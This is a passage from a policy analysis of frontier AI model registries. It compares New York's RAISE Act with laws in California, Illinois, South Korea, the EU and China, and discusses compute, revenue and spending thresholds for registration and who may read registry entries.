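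The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A developer that uses an internal model for much of its AI research might conclude that the model poses no such risk, and say little about how it uses the model. ARI's proposal would require companies to disclose the part AI plays in building AI, whatever they thought of the risk.

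The Act may also have a geographical gap. Registering a company does not by itself bring all its models under the Act, which applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A developer could argue that a model it trained in California, and uses only there, is not covered until New Yorkers can use it. The argument would fail if staff in a New York office worked with the model, and a cautious company would probably report the model anyway.

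New York will learn about a model later than the Commerce Department would have under its abandoned proposal, because a developer can't assess a model until it exists. But the summaries of these assessments should directly describe a model's dangers rather than its size.

### California and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office also receives incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours, and has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement.

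A company identifies itself to California as a large frontier developer when it sends the state a summary of its internal risks. New York's register also records owners and emergency contacts, and provides a public list of the companies that accept that the law covers them. The list may prove the most useful addition, because a journalist or a rival could notice a missing name. In California, an outsider can look for a company's published framework but has no official list to check.

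An earlier version of the California bill would have required public disclosure of assessments of internal models. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for the emergency office, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York adopted the same approach.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The report argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and work out in practice which companies the law should cover. The writing group included Cuéllar, a co-author of the 2023 registry proposal,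 who has since joined Anthropic, a company that the law regulates.

Illinois passed SB 315 in mid-2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes the law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. The law does not appear to include a register of developers. An audit could reveal more than New York's statement, because an auditor who can see a company's records may find an internal model that the company has not properly assessed. However, a compliance audit mainly tests whether a company has kept its promises, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

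Other states may follow the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in these three laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Registration is not part of that consensus. If converging state laws become a national standard in practice, as KPMG (2026) suggests, that standard would probably require published documents instead of a register.

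### New York's new office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will run the register. On 21 September, just over three months before enforcement begins, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

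Two other bodies will help DIGIT. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with the office to review companies' safety frameworks. In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that she had chosen its leader but was still hiring.

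A very small team could keep the register, because few companies train models this large and New York's revenue test excludes the smaller ones. Reviewing the quarterly summaries is much harder, because it requires technical staff who can tell a careful risk assessment from a superficial one and know what to ask next. The law lets the state recover the cost of such staff from developers, so the main obstacle may be finding qualified people who don't already work for those developers.

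### The proposed "RAISE Act 2.0"

A stronger law is under discussion, though the first has not yet taken effect. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November that the proposal would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit the computing power that AI companies use.

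Licensing auditors would not amount to licensing models, because an auditor could lose its license without any model becoming illegal. A limit on computing power would be a far bigger change, because it would restrict what a company may build.

Enforcing such a limit would also require a register of how much compute each developer has, how much it plans to use and on which training runs, not just names and addresses. The Commerce Department wanted to collect similar information in 2024. If legislators are seriously considering a limit, DIGIT has a good reason to use its existing powers to ask for those figures now.

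### Attempts to override state law

President Trump wants to limit state regulation of AI. His executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. Spangler reported that a White House official told Newsday a patchwork of conflicting state laws would weaken American innovation, and that Governor Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

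An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Spangler described the task force in September but reported no lawsuit against the RAISE Act. KPMG still warns that state AI laws may face legal challenges of this kind.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly justified for incident reports, because a company with users in both New York and California has to meet two deadlines and deal with two offices. It is much less justified for frameworks and transparency reports, since one document can satisfy both states. It is least justified for registration, because a company with revenue above $500 million has to provide its owners, addresses and contacts every two years. Payments to fund the state offices could become a larger burden if several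 states set up offices and charged the same developers.

A better argument for federal law is that it can reach further. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that governors acknowledge the federal government has more power over threats from AI. Congress could require a report on a model kept anywhere in the country, which would remove the doubt about models that never enter New York.

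Congress could also end New York's register without creating another. Both the bipartisan House draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would limit state AI laws. The House draft concerns only model development, so it might not fully remove the duty to file a statement. New York requires one from companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and the state could argue that the duty still applies to deploying and operating.

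If Congress required reporting without overriding state laws, companies would probably still have to register in New York. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reports if the rule is at least substantially equivalent and the company sends New York copies. It has no such exception for the disclosure statement.

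## Which models and companies must register

Every registry needs a rule for which developers must register. Governments and researchers have used or proposed six measures for this. CSIS found that frontier AI rules still differ from place to place in what they govern.

| Test | When the developer knows the result | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | EU and several US laws | Small models that became capable in other ways |
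| Company revenue | At the end of the financial year | New York, combined with compute | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Research spending | When it sets its budget | A 2025 proposal | Cheap but capable models |
| Measured capability | After training and testing | US voluntary review | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Number of users | After release | South Korea's rule on local representatives | Models used internally |
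| Public reach | Before release | China | Models used internally |

Only compute and research spending can easily create a duty to register before a model exists, because a developer plans both in advance.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

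Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below the 10^26 used in American laws. If later training adds 10%, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American threshold.

The formula works well for models with known specifications. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues give its training data as about 16 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10^25.

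Outsiders often don't know either number. In that case, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outside estimate is 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Officials who wanted to know whether the model in the example had passed 10^26 would have to ask its developer.

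### One model under six sets of rules

The table shows what would happen if the developer offered this model to the public in all of these places. It assumes that later training counts towards the total, as California's law expressly provides. Revenue is for the previous year.

| Rules | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, either revenue | 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $400 million | 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $600 million |
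|---|---|---|---|
| China | File the service | File the service | File the service |
| EU | Notify the Commission | Notify the Commission | Notify the Commission |
| US Commerce Department's abandoned proposal | No report on the model | Report the training | Report the training |
| New York, from January 2027 | No duty | Publish a transparency report and report incidents, but no registration | Register the company, with all the other duties of a large developer |
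| California, which has no register | No duty | Publish a transparency report and report incidents | Also send summaries of risks from internal use |
| South Korea, which has no register | No duty under the advanced-AI safety rule | Submit risk-management results, if the model meets two further conditions | The same |

A company with revenue of $600 million could avoid registering in New York by stopping its training 4% short of the threshold, and its model would be hardly any weaker. A company with revenue of $400 million would not have to register even if it trained the full model.

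New York's revenue test is meant to spare smaller companies, but any company can supply the corporate details for registration in an afternoon. Smaller companies benefit more from avoiding the quarterly risk summaries and a share of the new office's costs. New York could have required every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to register, and reserved those heavier duties for large developers.

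### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models that it believes developers trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 also reached this threshold. It estimates that only two of the 33 exceeded 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a much more speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

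No comparable public count appears to exist for 2026. The number above 10^25 has probably grown a good deal, as Bertuzzi predicted in April.

Two groups have forecast how many AI models will exceed computing-power thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They divided the share used for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the cost of the largest training run and estimated how many other models would come close to it.

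| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's span a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario for AI investment. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable, publicly known models, so they leave out models that companies never reveal. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A registry that covered internal models, or required a separate entry for each version, would have more entries than these figures suggest.

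A simple registry could handle a few hundred entries. China's list of filed services already has more than a thousand. But officials could not study several hundred models closely, and by 2030 a threshold of 10^26 would include many that were well behind the leading models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

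Compute thresholds made the most sense when developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Regulators could track the chips and money that went into these runs and roughly predict what the resulting model could do. Caputo (2025) argued that this period was ending, with serious consequences for rules based on compute thresholds.

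A threshold based on training compute does not count the computing power a model uses after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is the usual example. OpenAI trained it to reason through a question before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good results. The model performs better when it has more time to reason, which uses more computing power after training.

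Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o3-mini, a small model from the same series as o1, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later. Epoch AI thinks training the small models in the series probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore have trained a model as good as o1 in these fields without reaching even the EU's threshold.

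Small models can also work together. Developers increasingly divide a difficult task among many copies of a model running at the same time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models are less dangerous than one large one. A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so it would miss a group of small models that each fall below it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, creates a similar problem. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability at a much lower cost, and it may fall below the threshold if only the final training counts.

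Training is also becoming more efficient. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) questions fixed compute limits because of better model designs and sparse training, which skips some of the usual calculations. McKernon and colleagues accept that a 2030 model could be far more capable than a 2027 model with the same size, data and compute. They would therefore require developers to file a new registry entry for any version released more than two years after the original.

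One possible correction is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method achieved the same result with half the computation, each operation using that method would count as two. But someone would have to measure the improvement, and a developer with a secret method would have little reason to help.

Progress in automated research could widen the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a registered model to find a more efficient design and then trains a stronger successor below the threshold. Counting the first model's compute towards the second would close that gap, but it would be hard to tell how much of the discovery was the model's work rather than people's.

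### Disputes over what to count

Even a simple threshold requires rules about which operations count. The model in the example used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so counting 4.2% more operations would take it over 10^26.

Suppose another model of the same size wrote 6 trillion of the first model's 40 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the model makes predictions without adjusting its parameters. Generating this data would therefore have taken 2 × 400 billion × 6 trillion operations, or 4.8 × 10^24. If regulators count those operations, the first model's total rises to 1.008 × 10^26, and it passes the threshold before any later training.

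A hardware failure could have the same effect. If it forced the developer to repeat 5% of the training run, the repeated work would add 4.8 × 10^24 operations without improving the finished model.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computation, abandoned branches of development, data preparation, and the teacher models used in distillation. It argues mainly that developers could otherwise hide large parts of their work from oversight. It would exclude openly available resources.

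Synthetic data and teacher models make the final model more capable, which is a good reason to count the computing power used to produce them toward a registration threshold. The case for counting failed experiments is weaker. If two companies build identical models but one makes more mistakes along the way, only that company might have to register.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same numerical threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model would be covered in one state but not another. They also expect some developers to keep their models just below the threshold, which would lead regulators to conduct expensive audits of training practices.

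These disputes affect only models close to a threshold. The example is so far above the EU's threshold that a few per cent makes no difference. A government mainly interested in models above 10^26 could require registration from half that level, so most disputes about synthetic data and failed runs would concern models it cared less about.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Much of this criticism applies less to a registry than to stricter rules. A poor measure can do serious damage if a compute threshold decides which models a government may ban. In a registry, the threshold only decides who must submit an entry, so a mistake means that a company does some unneeded paperwork or that officials have to find out about a model in another way.

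*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute mainly for an initial screen to find models that need closer examination. Both it and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguish thresholds above, at and below the current frontier. A threshold above the frontier covers only new models, whose abilities are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier also covers existing models that may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is more cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

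Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical property of models to use than compute. They also expect the strongest models to pass today's thresholds as training runs grow. For the leading companies, then, the more immediate danger is that a fixed threshold will include too many models rather than too few.

McKernon and colleagues would add other tests so that a model had to register if it met any one of them:

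- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 training tokens
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data about a high-risk subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if someone has shown that it makes such dangerous work easier

The second and third tests add fairly little. By the 6ND formula, a model trained on 10^14 tokens already passes 10^26 FLOP if it has more than about 167 billion active parameters, so the token test adds only smaller models trained on unusually large amounts of data. The fourth test matters more, because the model in the example would not meet any of the first three tests before its later training but would have to register if an evaluation showed that it made cyberattacks easier.

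### Testing capabilities or counting users

A capability test comes closest to measuring what officials want to know, but it works badly as the only trigger for registration. Dangerous abilities may first appear during training, when developers find them hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. Capability tests work better as a supplement to a compute threshold, as in the EU, where the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

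The more users a model has, the more people a failure could affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an attack on a model that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on could cause widespread disruption, even if the model could not itself do anything catastrophic. The EU's AI Act includes reach among the criteria for designation and presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users.

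A registration threshold based on user numbers does not help officials find a powerful model before its release, and it leaves out models that a company uses only for its own research. It is also hard to apply to open models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn how many people run it. China's public-reach test applies earlier but also leaves out internal models.

### Registering companies instead

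Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should apply frontier AI rules to large developers instead of individual models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on computing power.

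Companies change less often than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods.

A rule based on the size of each model could miss risks that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no specialist knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

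Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the business can make a safe product risky. Drug regulators instead focus on individual products, because drugs take years to develop and do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

Company-based regulation also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any important new capabilities or dangerous behaviour in its systems, and report major decisions in between. These duties would apply whether the company called a system a new model, an update or a product.

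This argument is persuasive about who should have to report, but it does not justify leaving information about models out of the register. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow rules that require large companies to disclose details of their models and how they use them internally. A government could use research spending to decide who must register and then ask each company for a list of its largest training runs.

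Research spending is also hard to define. The sample law covers research meant to produce models with reasoning comparable to a typical person's, and a company with many AI projects could argue about which ones qualify. A large technology company might also divide the cost of its data centres between research and ordinary services so as to stay below the threshold. Revenue is easier to verify from financial accounts, but it is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would meet the research spending threshold but not New York's revenue threshold.

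New York's rule combines the two approaches by covering companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that combining a model-based trigger with duties for the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. For example, a company with enormous revenue could stay outside the law by building highly capable models just below 10^26 FLOP.

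Ball has since worked at the White House and, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, now works at OpenAI, which a spending test would certainly cover.

### Small developers and open models

A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. New York partly addresses this problem by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

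Thresholds based on revenue or research spending can miss smaller developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and $700 million in research spending would fall below both New York's revenue threshold and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold. It could still train the model in the example to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and publish the weights, and nobody could recall them afterward. If the company published them in the EU, the EU's notification duty would apply regardless of its revenue.

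Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-based rules might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They still think large developers would need special attention, because the newest risks would probably appear in their models first, but say they have no very good answer for other developers. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries, so they favour investment in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse.

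A registry can cover more developers than a demanding safety law because registering takes less work than complying with such a law. The most practical rule would probably require any company that passes either a compute threshold or a spending threshold to register. Large companies would stay on the register even if more efficient training brought their models below the compute threshold, and a smaller developer would have to register if it trained a very large model. The rule would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model with little compute.

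### South Korea and other countries

South Korea has chosen the same number as the American laws but added two further conditions. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, explains in comments from August 2026 that the Act's advanced-AI safety duties apply only if a model:

1. used at least 10^26 FLOP in cumulative training
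2. uses the most advanced technology
3. risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights

A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. These submissions would give the ministry a record of the models that companies accept as covered, although they are not a registry. Companies could use the third condition to argue that a very large model falls outside the rules.

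A separate Korean rule takes user numbers into account. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says a foreign company with no office in the country may have to appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds: about $662 million in annual revenue, about $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million Korean users a day over three months. The company in the example would fall below the first threshold with either $400 million or $600 million in revenue, but it would easily pass the second if it earned most of that money from AI services.

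It is unclear how many models meet the Korean compute test. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere did, although the government expected some to soon. Epoch AI, however, had estimated that Grok-3 used more than four times the threshold. The Korean government may have relied on different figures or counted only confirmed ones. When developers do not publish their compute, it can be hard to tell which models are covered.

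The ministry's draft rules for calculating compute count all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but let companies exclude operations that did not "materially contribute" to better performance. The Business Software Alliance complains that the draft does not define this phrase. A developer could perhaps leave out a failed experiment, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would include.

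The draft also places all the duties on a company that modifies someone else's model enough to bring it under the law. Suppose one company trained the example model to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and another added the final 10%. According to the alliance, the second company could have to assess risks from the entire development process, including training data it had never seen, while the original developer would have no duties. In the EU, the original developer would have to notify the Commission, and the second company's contribution would be well below the one-third that makes a company a provider.

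The alliance wants to limit the second company's responsibility to its own changes. That would be fairer, but it could leave nobody in Korea responsible for most of the model. For a registry, it would be better if each company filed an entry and the second entry linked to the first.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the information technology think tank ITIF, calls Korea's compute threshold a blunt obligation and argues for oversight based on performance. ZDNet Korea reported in November 2026 that Australia was also preparing a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI.

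### Keeping thresholds up to date

A fixed compute threshold becomes easier to reach as chips improve and companies spend more. California's vetoed SB 1047 was meant to limit this problem by covering only models that used 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million in computing. As computing became cheaper, a model would have had to use more of it to reach the $100 million threshold.

Each government has its own procedure for changing its threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's figure without a new act of parliament. South Korea sets its figure in a government decree, and a working group that started in March 2026 is expected to consider whether compute is still the right test. California requires a state department to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

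Kumar and Manning studied a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their central forecast, 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number passing a fixed threshold would increase every year. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, the moving threshold would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

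If the largest run used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the model in the example would have to register. If another developer then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a new model identical to the one in the example would not have to register. This keeps the register focused on the leaders, but it exempts a model just as dangerous as one that had to register earlier.

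A moving threshold would also be hard for developers to apply because they do not know how much compute their rivals use, so officials would have to publish a new figure regularly, perhaps once a year. Officials could calculate that figure accurately only if developers were already reporting their largest training runs.

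## Who may read the entries

A government that runs a registry cannot publish everything a developer tells it about a frontier model, because some of the information would help rivals and some would help attackers. But if only officials read an entry, nobody outside government can notice a mistake in it. Legislators therefore have to decide who may see each kind of information.

### What publication would cost

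McKernon and colleagues regard much of what a registry would hold as commercially sensitive or hazardous. Some of it needs protection for only a few months, and some for years.

| Information | What publication could cost | How long it needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, address and owners | Very little | Not at all |
| Training compute and dates | Rivals learn the developer's plans | Mostly until release |
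| Data sources | Rivals copy the selection; copyright owners may sue | Perhaps years |
| Architecture and training methods | Rivals save the cost of the research | Until others discover the same methods |
| Security arrangements, hardware locations, people with access | Thieves and saboteurs learn where to start | As long as the arrangements are in use |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | Criminals learn what the model can do and how to make it do so | As long as people can use the model |

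If a developer learned in March that a competitor would finish an enormous training run in August, it might rush out its own model in July and cut short the safety tests. McKernon and colleagues fear this kind of race. Once the competitor released its model in August, the amount of compute used to train it would be much less sensitive. Outsiders can already roughly estimate a released model's compute, so publishing a rounded figure would reveal little more.

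Results on dangerous capabilities are the hardest case, because the public has the strongest interest in them and they could also do the most harm. Officials could publish the finding that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, to warn companies that might buy the model or have to defend against it. They could withhold the prompts that drew out that help, which would mainly be useful to attackers. New York will require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, so it would be hard to justify keeping the overall finding secret in a registry.

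Developers can also claim trade secrecy for a great deal of information. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that almost anything can be a trade secret in American law if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Even the fact that a developer is working on a particular capability could qualify. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for cigarette ingredients and staff diversity figures.

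A company may therefore have a plausible legal claim to secrecy even when its real reason for wanting it is different. For example, a developer may want to keep its data sources secret to stop rivals from copying a carefully chosen dataset, but it may also want to stop authors from finding out that it used their books.

### What secrecy costs

McKernon and colleagues argue that a private registry would be easier to set up, partly because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from developers. The reduced scrutiny is also its main weakness. If a developer typed 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, a researcher reading a public entry might notice that the figure was far too low for such a capable model. In a private registry, the error could remain until an official questioned it.

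If the entries are secret, officials would also have to interpret them without much help. A small office might have nobody who could tell whether a company's biological tests were demanding, though dozens of university scientists could. Outsiders could not judge the officials' work either, as with the Commerce Department's 2024 survey.

When companies publish documents themselves, they keep information secret by redacting it. In 2025 Hattingh criticised draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois for letting developers black out whatever they considered a trade secret, with no procedure for contesting the claim. According to the New York State Senate's text of the state's final law, a developer that redacts a framework or transparency report must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The section does not require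 the developer to send that version to the state, and it still provides no way to challenge a redaction.

A registry could partly fix this by requiring the full text in the confidential entry, so that officials would know what the public was missing.

### Confidentiality rules in each system

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they obtain. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete suits an investigation better than a registry, because officials need old entries to see how quickly training runs are growing. The Commission could reasonably argue that it therefore still needs them.

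The abandoned US federal scheme had the strictest protection. Under the Defense Production Act, a company could make its answers confidential by asking. An official who wilfully disclosed them risked up to a year in prison, unless the president had lifted the secrecy. China's 2023 measures require officials involved in assessments and inspections to keep commercial secrets. Because the public part of an entry reveals so little, this duty covers nearly everything a company submits.

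California and New York exempt certain reports from their public-records laws, which let anyone request government documents. The California Legislature adopted findings on what the secrecy protects and why it is necessary, because the state's constitution requires legislators to justify such exemptions. The table compares California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, with New York's section on reporting.

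| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reports exempt from public-records law | Incidents, internal-use risks and whistleblowers' reports | Incidents and internal-use risks |
| Staff who may read reports on internal use | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorised to know |
| Who else may receive incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
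| Who else may receive summaries of internal-use risks | Nobody named in the law | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
| Annual report with anonymised totals of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use reported under section 1421, but the duty to send the quarterly summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably protect the summaries anyway, since the law elsewhere calls for a confidential way to submit them.

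The exemption does not mention the disclosure statement that developers file to register. Unless another provision protects the statement, a journalist could request all of it, and the state could withhold parts only under the general exceptions in its public-records law. That seems reasonable for a document about owners and addresses. If New York later required the statement to include compute figures or a list of unreleased models, it would need to protect those parts.

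### A short public entry and a full private one

Most established registers publish some of their information and restrict access to the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes basic facts about a drug and its approval status, but keeps proprietary details such as clinical trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes a substance's classification and labelling, so that people can use it safely, but not its full composition or manufacturing process. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) restricts most of its database on nuclear material to authorised staff and member states, because a thief could use a list of quantities and locations.

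McKernon and colleagues recommend that anyone be able to look up whether a particular developer has registered a particular model, but that only approved officials see the rest of the registry.

This advice calls for more secrecy than the risks require. A public entry could also give a released model's product names, release date and rounded compute, the date of the last update, and the kinds of dangerous capability the developer had tested for. Most of this is already public or can be roughly estimated. The list of tests would be especially useful because outsiders could see if a developer had not tested for biological risks, and nothing in the list would help a criminal.

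Officials could ease the shortage of expertise by showing selected confidential entries to outside scientists who sign secrecy agreements and have no stake in a rival developer. California's need-to-know rule leaves some room for this if the state hires the scientists. New York could perhaps share entries with the research centre at Binghamton University, which is part of the state university system.

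The first version of these rules matters because promises of secrecy can be hard to withdraw. McKernon and colleagues say a registry should be confidential "initially", which suggests that governments could widen access later. Hattingh warns that American courts may block this. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and trade secrets count as property.

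In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency could be a taking of property only if the agency had promised secrecy when it received the data. In 2002 an appeals court went further and protected cigarette ingredients without an explicit promise, because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret.

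A state that guarantees permanent secrecy now might therefore have to pay if it published the same entries in 2030. Hattingh would avoid this by including an exception from the start for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks. A state could also argue that disclosure is a condition of registration, since courts are more willing to accept disclosure in return for a benefit. But that argument is less certain if a company cannot do business without registering. The safest course is to tell developers on the form which answers officials may publish, and when.

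### Why buyers need a public list

McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by having business customers check that the models they use are registered. Those customers must be able to find out which models are registered, so the otherwise private registry needs a public part.

They compare the check to existing rules that make businesses verify the people they deal with. American pharmacies must confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and banks must verify their customers' identities. A phone maker that wanted to build a model into its products would look up the model by its unique identifier. The developer could also display a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. Governments could delay the buyers' duty by 6 to 12 months to give companies time to learn about it.

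Under the scheme, buyers would need to check only models above the registration threshold, but they usually do not know a model's training compute. A search that found nothing would not show whether the developer had broken the law or the model was too small to need an entry. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. A public list of exemptions would be more reliable for well-known models near the threshold, because one answer from officials could serve thousands of buyers.

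Names would also cause problems. A company may sell one model under several names or update it without changing the name, and the 2024 design lets related versions share an entry. The public list would therefore have to connect each product to its entry. It should also leave out unreleased models, because a rival could otherwise find them by searching for likely names.

### Protecting the registry itself

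A full registry would hold details from all developers in one place, so a break-in could expose more than a break-in at any one developer. McKernon and colleagues recommend protecting registries against both physical and online attacks, based on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. California has put its reporting portal under its cybersecurity centre, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES.

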